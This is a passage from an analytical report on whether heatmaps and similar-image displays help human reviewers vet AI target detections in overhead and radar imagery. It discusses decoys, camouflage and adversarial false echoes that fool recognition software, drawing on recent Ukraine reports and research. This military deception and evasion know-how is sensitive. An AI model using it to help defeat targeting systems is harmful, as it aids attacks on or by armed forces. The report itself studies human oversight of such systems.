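| Morrison and colleagues | Satellite images before and after disasters | Untrained online workers | Human explanations presented as an AI's | A real model, its explanations and military targets |
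| Kneusel and Mozer | Satellite images | Untrained online participants | Boxes or a tint based on the network's confidence | Reasons for the detections |

The sonar result probably applies better to radar than to camera images. Sonar and radar operators both have to interpret bright echoes and shadows, and they cannot learn what an echo means from a heatmap that covers it. In a sharp camera image, an analyst can recognise a fence or a row of parked lorries, so heat on the background would be easier to interpret. It is unknown whether that would lead to better decisions.

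### What expertise could change

Expertise could make an explanation more useful. An expert who sees a heatmap highlight a vehicle's shadow may know whether that shadow distinguishes the reported type from others, while a novice has to trust the highlighting. The experiments with dog breeds and unfamiliar numerals suggest that people accept more wrong labels when they cannot check the image themselves, so trained reviewers should be harder to mislead. But a heatmap adds less if they can already judge the object well.

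The results from medicine resemble those from sonar. Müller reports that Jin and colleagues (2024) found no improvement from heatmaps in grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and that performance with heatmaps was no better than the AI's own. Jungmann and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps raised diagnostic accuracy for breast cancer only when accompanied by the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The predictions and scores alone could have produced that gain.

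Signal detection theory offers one reason why experts might gain little. Suppose a reviewer can tell right from wrong detections with a sensitivity of d₁ by looking at the chip, and that the heatmap alone would allow a sensitivity of d₂. If the two sources err independently and the reviewer weighs them ideally, their combined sensitivity is

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

The table shows the false acceptance rate for reviewers who lean neither towards accepting nor towards rejecting. The d′ values for its weak and strong heatmaps come from the earlier invented example, where well-placed heat had a d′ of 0.44 when it also appeared in 80% of wrong detections and 1.81 when it appeared in 30%.

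| Reviewer's own d′ | No heatmap | Weak heatmap | Strong heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (novice) | 31% | 29% | 15% |
| 2.5 (expert) | 11% | 10% | 6% |

The weak heatmap hardly helps either reviewer, and the expert gains least. Real reviewers would probably gain less than the formula predicts, because they don't weigh evidence ideally and because heatmaps can mislead them in the same cases as the object itself. Reviewers who trust a heatmap too much could even do worse than they would without it.

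A trial would need nearly 13,000 decisions on wrong detections in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 31% to 29% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 110 to detect the fall from 31% to 15%, and about 600 to detect the expert's fall from 11% to 6%. These numbers assume that all decisions are independent, so a trial in which each operator judges many chips would need more. A trial of ordinary size with no significant result is therefore evidence against a strong benefit, but it doesn't rule out a weak one that would make little practical difference.

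Very little research directly compares experts with less experienced people. Only about six of the 68 studies in Müller's review recruited people with expertise in the images. Only the bone-fracture study by Famiglini and colleagues examined how the effect of heatmaps depended on such expertise, and it compared different styles of heatmap. It is therefore too early to say whether trained analysts benefit more or less from heatmaps than novices do. A useful trial would measure how well each analyst judges chips without help, then test whether the effect of heatmaps depends on that score. Job titles or years of service would be a poorer guide, since an analyst with long experience of camera images may be new to radar.

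### Time pressure

Heatmaps slowed down clinicians reading chest X-rays as well as the sonar operators. At the clinicians' speeds, a reviewer working for eight hours without a break would check about 727 chips with heatmaps, compared with 800 without them. If the heatmaps didn't improve decisions, the organisation would lose 73 reviews without any benefit.

The delay does not always occur. Müller reports that Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps sped up doctors' diagnosis of an eye disease, although they did not make it more accurate overall. The disease leaves small signs scattered across an image of the retina, so the heatmaps may have shortened the search. If so, they should save less time on a chip with one vehicle in the middle. Only about ten of the studies in the review measured time.

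A measured delay doesn't show how people would use heatmaps under a deadline. They might ignore the heatmap and lose nothing, or they might glance at it instead of examining the object, which would be worse than having no heatmap. Finding out would require a trial that gives reviewers with and without heatmaps the same time limit and compares their decisions. Without a limit, an improvement may simply come from looking longer, as it may have in the image-search experiment.

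Müller reports that, in an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023) with images of digits, heatmaps made people agree more often with the AI's uncertain predictions and less often with its confident ones. If reviewers reacted the same way, showing heatmaps only when the network is unsure would save time, but the heatmaps would appear where they most encourage false acceptances.

### Rare targets

Military targets are rare in most overhead imagery, so even a good detector can produce far more wrong detections than right ones. If 50 of 1,000 detections are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of those and 10% of the other 950, the reviewer passes on 45 real targets and 95 false ones. Accepting another 1% of the wrong detections would add 9.5 false targets, while accepting another 1% of the right ones would add only 0.5 real targets.

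A display that makes reviewers more willing to accept any proposed target would therefore add many more false targets than real ones. The eye-disease study by Sayres and colleagues suggests the same risk, because heatmaps led to more diagnoses in both sick and healthy patients. Healthy patients far outnumber sick ones in general screening, so the extra false diagnoses could easily outnumber the extra correct ones.

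Experiments rarely reproduce such proportions. About 46% of the image pairs in the dataset that Morrison and colleagues used show no building damage, but they excluded those pairs because they wanted participants to judge and locate a particular damaged building. Participants therefore never saw the AI report damage in an undamaged scene, the closest equivalent to a detection on empty ground. The AI's damage rating was also wrong in only one of the four cases each participant saw.

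People may also behave differently once they know how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who finds that 19 out of 20 detections are false may start rejecting almost everything, and the main danger would then be rejecting real targets. Heatmaps might help here, since the best result for them in the ImageNet experiment was that people rejected fewer correct labels. But those people saw familiar objects and a very different mix of right and wrong labels.

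If one detection in 20 is correct, an operator would have to review 1,000 chips to test this with 50 decisions on real targets. At the clinicians' pace of 36 seconds per case, that would take each operator ten hours per condition. Researchers could shorten the trial by including a larger share of real targets, but operators would notice that the detector was unusually reliable and might accept its reports more readily than they would at work.

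## Decoys, look-alikes and vehicles missing from the library

A faithful heatmap can point to the trees behind a farm lorry as the reason a model mistook it for a launcher. It won't expose a decoy this way, because a decoy has many of the features that the model learned from real targets. The heatmap falls on the object and the nearest labelled images show real launchers, so a reviewer who checks both carefully will still find nothing wrong.

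If the displays look the same for a decoy as for a real launcher, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the reviewer should ignore them. The HIVE experiment suggests that ignoring them is hard, since its heatmaps led people to accept wrong labels.

A civilian lorry that happens to look like a launcher causes the same difficulty. A decoy's maker, however, can choose what to imitate and where to put the decoy, so the surroundings may also support the false report.

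### Decoys in recent wars

The best-known recent cases come from Ukraine and involve camera images. In August 2022, the Washington Post described wooden copies of American rocket launchers, citing senior US and Ukrainian officials and photographs. According to the Press Herald's version of the report, the copies could be indistinguishable from real artillery through the cameras of Russian drones, which sent the copies' positions to ships armed with cruise missiles. The Kyiv Independent's summary of the report, *Washington Post* (2022), quotes an anonymous Ukrainian official as saying that the copies drew at least ten missiles in a few weeks. In Michigan Public's *A war with recurring themes* (2022), Ben Hodges, a retired US general, also described Russia firing cruise missiles at wooden targets.

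Nearly all such claims come from the side that set out the decoys or from its supporters. Successes are also easier to notice than failures, because a decoy that an analyst recognises and ignores leaves no strike damage. The reports therefore can't show how often decoys work, but they make it credible that people looking at drone video can mistake a good copy for the real thing. It is unclear whether recognition software played any part in these cases.

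Attempts to deceive software directly are more recent, and the evidence for them is weaker. In November 2026, Russian troops were placing mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The report says they were probably meant for drones with machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should try to deceive automated classifiers as well as commanders. He fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He says that he is proposing that decoys could deceive classifiers and has not observed it.

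Other reports describe attempts to hide real targets. Russia laid tyres on parked bombers, and The Defense Post reported Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer vision models would then struggle to identify a plane. Russia has also painted military vehicles in vivid stripes. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), aerospace researcher Todd Humphreys explains that such vehicles no longer look like the classifier's training images, but that any one pattern would work only until somebody retrained the classifier. These methods cause the software to miss targets, and explanations of the detections it does report cannot reveal the missed ones. If the software instead reports a striped lorry as something else, a person can probably see the mistake without an explanation.

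Some stories of successful deception may be false. In March 2026, a defence analyst suggested that a helicopter destroyed in an Israeli strike video was a painting on concrete in Iran, but Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* reports no independent confirmation. The fact-checker Full Fact found signs of manipulation in a widely shared image of strikes on supposed painted decoys, according to Dagens' *Experts question authenticity of widely shared airstrike images*.

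None of these reports describes a heatmap or a display of similar images in use. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, said that a person approves every strike, even when AI helps to recognise targets, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. People therefore do fill the reviewer's role, but there is no public record of explanations helping or misleading them over a decoy.

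### Where the displays could still help

A heatmap might help a reviewer spot a decoy that imitates one part of a target well and the rest badly. If the heat covers only the launch tubes, for example, the reviewer knows that the model relied on them and can check whether the cab and wheels also fit. This requires a heatmap fine enough to separate the parts, which Grad-CAM usually cannot provide for a small vehicle. The reviewer would also need to know what heatmaps for real launchers look like, because if the model always relies on the tubes, heat there is no sign of a decoy.

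A heatmap can also mislead a reviewer by drawing attention to the part that the decoy imitates best. Müller cites a study in which chess players tended to miss important features that the heatmap left unmarked. A reviewer studying the convincing tubes could similarly miss that the wheels are unconvincing.

Adding known decoys to the library makes the similar-image display more likely to reveal a decoy, provided that the network's features separate decoys from real targets. Suppose a library holds 100 images of launchers and five of a known decoy, and the display shows the three images nearest to the chip. If the features do not separate the two, the three images are in effect a random draw from the 105. At least one decoy image then appears about 14% of the time, whether the chip shows a decoy or a launcher, so seeing one does not help an analyst tell which it is.

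Suppose that developers train the network to separate decoys from real launchers, and that a decoy image then appears for 80% of decoys and 5% of real launchers. If one launcher report in five is a decoy, seeing a decoy image raises the probability of a decoy from 20% to 80%, and not seeing one lowers it to about 5%. A network this good could also report "decoy" itself, but the images would still let the reviewer check that report against examples.

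Maurin also expects that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake, and that a decoy may therefore work best when an opponent first sees it. The library is least useful then, because nobody has yet collected and labelled an image of the decoy.

The display could instead always show the nearest known decoy beside the nearest real target and let the reviewer compare them. This resembles the rival-class display for birds, which reduced false acceptances but also led people to reject more correct labels. That side effect could be serious here, because Maurin counts deception as successful if the opponent can no longer tell what matters. A display that made reviewers doubt every real launcher would therefore also help the deceiver.

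Better evidence for identifying a decoy would come from outside the network, such as from another kind of sensor or earlier images of the site. If a second sensor's image conflicts with the first, the reviewer gains information that no explanation of the first model's output could provide.

### Vehicles missing from the library

A vehicle missing from the library can cause a similar mistake without any deception. The library may also have images of a vehicle from some angles but not others. Shaya simulated this partial gap with the 40 civilian vehicle models in ATRNet-STAR, using 230 training chips per model. In each run, ten models had all their chips at one depression angle and none at the angle used for testing, while the other 30 had theirs divided equally between the two angles. Shaya ran the test with four different groups of ten, so that each model lacked chips at the test angle once,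 and compared the results with networks trained without any chips at that angle.

| Training angle of the missing models | Test angle | Accuracy on them, no model seen at the test angle | Accuracy on them, other 30 models seen there | Their chips assigned to one of the 30 | Accuracy on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% | 85.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% |
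| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% | 68.6% |

With a gap of 45 degrees, making the library more complete for the other 30 models reduced accuracy on the missing ten from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing models' chips to one of those 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing among all 40. It assigned 1.5% to the wrong missing model, so in about 98% of its mistakes it chose a vehicle it had seen at the test angle.

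Shaya suggests that the network uses signs of the angle in the image as a clue to the class. Every training chip at 60 degrees shows one of the 30 models, so ruling out the other ten whenever a chip looks as if it came from that angle causes no extra mistakes in training. The rule fails only when one of the ten appears at 60 degrees in the test.

The drop was small at a gap of 15 degrees, and the experiment covered only three pairs of angles. The largest gap also involved the steepest test angle, which was the hardest in Shaya's other tests, so the size of the gap may not explain the whole drop. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident identifications but reports only the labels, not the confidence scores. The network had no "unknown" option, so it had to choose a label even if its confidence score was low, and a low score might have warned a reviewer in some cases.

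People using the model might not notice the problem, because at 60 degrees it still named 68.6% of the 30 known vehicle models correctly, which could seem respectable for a task with 40 classes. But if all 40 vehicle models appeared equally often, at least 23% of the reports naming one of the 30 would be about a vehicle from the missing ten.

Shaya did not retrieve similar images, so we can only infer what a reviewer would see. The neighbours would probably be known vehicles at the same angle as the chip, mostly with the label the network gave it. Suppose the network describes each image by two numbers, the first changing mainly with the angle and the second mainly with the vehicle. A chip of a missing lorry at 60 degrees is at (4, 1). The library's image of the same lorry at 15 degrees is at (1, 1), a distance of 3. A different lorry at 60 degrees is at (4, 2.5), a distance of 1.5, so the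 display would show the wrong lorry first. Its shadow would be about as long as the one in the chip, which could make the match look even better to the reviewer.

Restricting the search to images from the same angle would remove the right vehicle, so an alert about missing views is essential. As a related safeguard, Shaya proposes calculating the gap in angle for each candidate class and referring the chip to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to include classes that the network did not report. In Shaya's experiment, the reported class usually had images at exactly the right angle, so checking only that class would have revealed no problem.

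This would give the reviewer a list of other vehicles to consider, which the neighbours might never include. Like a warning based on masking tests, it would not show which identifications are wrong.

A vehicle type missing from the library at every angle is a harder case, because the network cannot name it correctly and nobody can calculate an angle gap for it. Heatmaps may not help. Müller reports that when models made mistakes on images unlike their training data, people assessing the models tended to ignore the heatmaps and rely on the labels. They could do this because they could see that the labels were wrong, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise the vehicle cannot check the label this way.

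### False echoes in radar images

An opponent can also change how a real vehicle appears to radar, so that the software assigns it to the wrong class. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could warn a reviewer about such changes and mark where they were. They used MSTAR chips with one, two or three false echoes added to the vehicle. They say people struggle to see these echoes because radar images are hard to interpret.

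Their system first estimates whether a chip is unlike its training data. It classifies the chip many times with slightly different versions of the network, drawn from a range of plausible weights, and measures how much the versions disagree:

uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for an even split between two classes. If one version gives a 100% probability that the chip shows a tank and another gives 100% to a lorry, their average is 50% for each, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both versions give each class 50%, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The measure is therefore high when the versions disagree, but low when they all give similarly uncertain predictions for an image.

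With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 10% of untouched chips, the system detected 66% to 86% of the tampered ones. Half of the test chips had been tampered with, which is unlikely in practice. If 10 chips in 1,000 had been tampered with, the same rates would give 99 false alarms and seven to nine correct alarms. The researchers set the threshold using examples of the same kind of tampering, so the system might work less well against a new kind.

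For each tampered chip, the researchers then made a heatmap with an adapted form of Guided Backpropagation. They averaged the maps from the different versions of the network, gave less weight to pixels on which the versions disagreed, and kept only the highest-scoring pixels. The table shows the share of false echoes that these pixels included, with the lowest and highest results among three networks.

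| False echoes added | 10 pixels marked | 50 pixels marked | 100 pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7–73.6% | 81.3–90.7% | 88.7–94.4% |
| Two | 33.5–50.5% | 63.9–77.9% | 77.3–86.3% |
| Three | 23.5–36.3% | 54.9–67.0% | 68.9–79.6% |

Each chip had 88 by 88 pixels, so 50 pixels are less than 1% of the image. Including more than half of the false echoes in so small an area is a good result, and the most direct evidence that heatmaps can locate deliberate deception in radar images. But the measure counts only the false echoes that were marked, not the marked pixels unrelated to the tampering. A map of an untouched chip would also have 50 marked pixels.

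No reviewers took part in the study, and it is doubtful how much the maps would help them. Real parts of a vehicle also produce bright points, so a reviewer who sees a marked point still has to decide whether it belongs there. Ye and colleagues could compare each tampered chip with the original, but a reviewer would not have the original. The method they used, Guided Backpropagation, also failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so it might be marking prominent points whether or not they affected the output. Ye and colleagues did not compare their maps with a simple one that marks the brightest pixels.

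The results also don't carry over directly to decoys. The false echoes changed the network's answer through a few points, so a map of influential pixels could highlight them. A decoy that resembles a real launcher as a whole might have no such points, and it might not trigger the uncertainty alarm either, because it looks like the training data. The alarm may be more likely to flag a vehicle missing from the library, but Ye and colleagues did not test that.

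### Mistakes that people can recognise

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that heatmaps can alert people to unusual errors. The study used "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that a recognition network confidently mislabels but people recognise easily. No attacker was involved, although Müller's review describes the images as adversarial attacks.

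The researchers divided 160 people equally among four displays: no explanation, heatmaps, examples, or both. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. When the network was wrong, the two labels were its answer and the true one. The examples were two images from each class. Software chose them to lead a simulated learner to the network's answer, so they were not simply the nearest images. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for an average participant and class, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

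| Type of photograph | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would identify the same things they did, so they predicted its mistakes much less often than chance. Heatmaps helped people predict both kinds of mistake, and helped significantly more with the adversarial photographs. Folke and colleagues suggest that the network responds to strange features in these photographs, and that heatmaps make this visible. Examples helped less, and adding them to heatmaps did not help further.

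But even with heatmaps, people predicted the network's mistakes on adversarial photographs only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two labels. Both heatmaps and examples also made people worse at predicting the network's correct answers, and examples did so more. Some of the improvement on mistakes may therefore have come from people expecting more mistakes in general. In Nguyen and colleagues' dog-breed and ImageNet experiment, where people accepted or rejected labels on deliberately altered photographs, Grad-CAM did not help.

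In most of Folke and colleagues' photographs, people could see what the object was, so they could easily have accepted or rejected the network's label without a heatmap. The same may be true of a striped lorry that the software reports as something else. But with a good decoy, the reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the network, possibly because of the same features. If so, the heatmap would mark the parts that had already convinced the reviewer.
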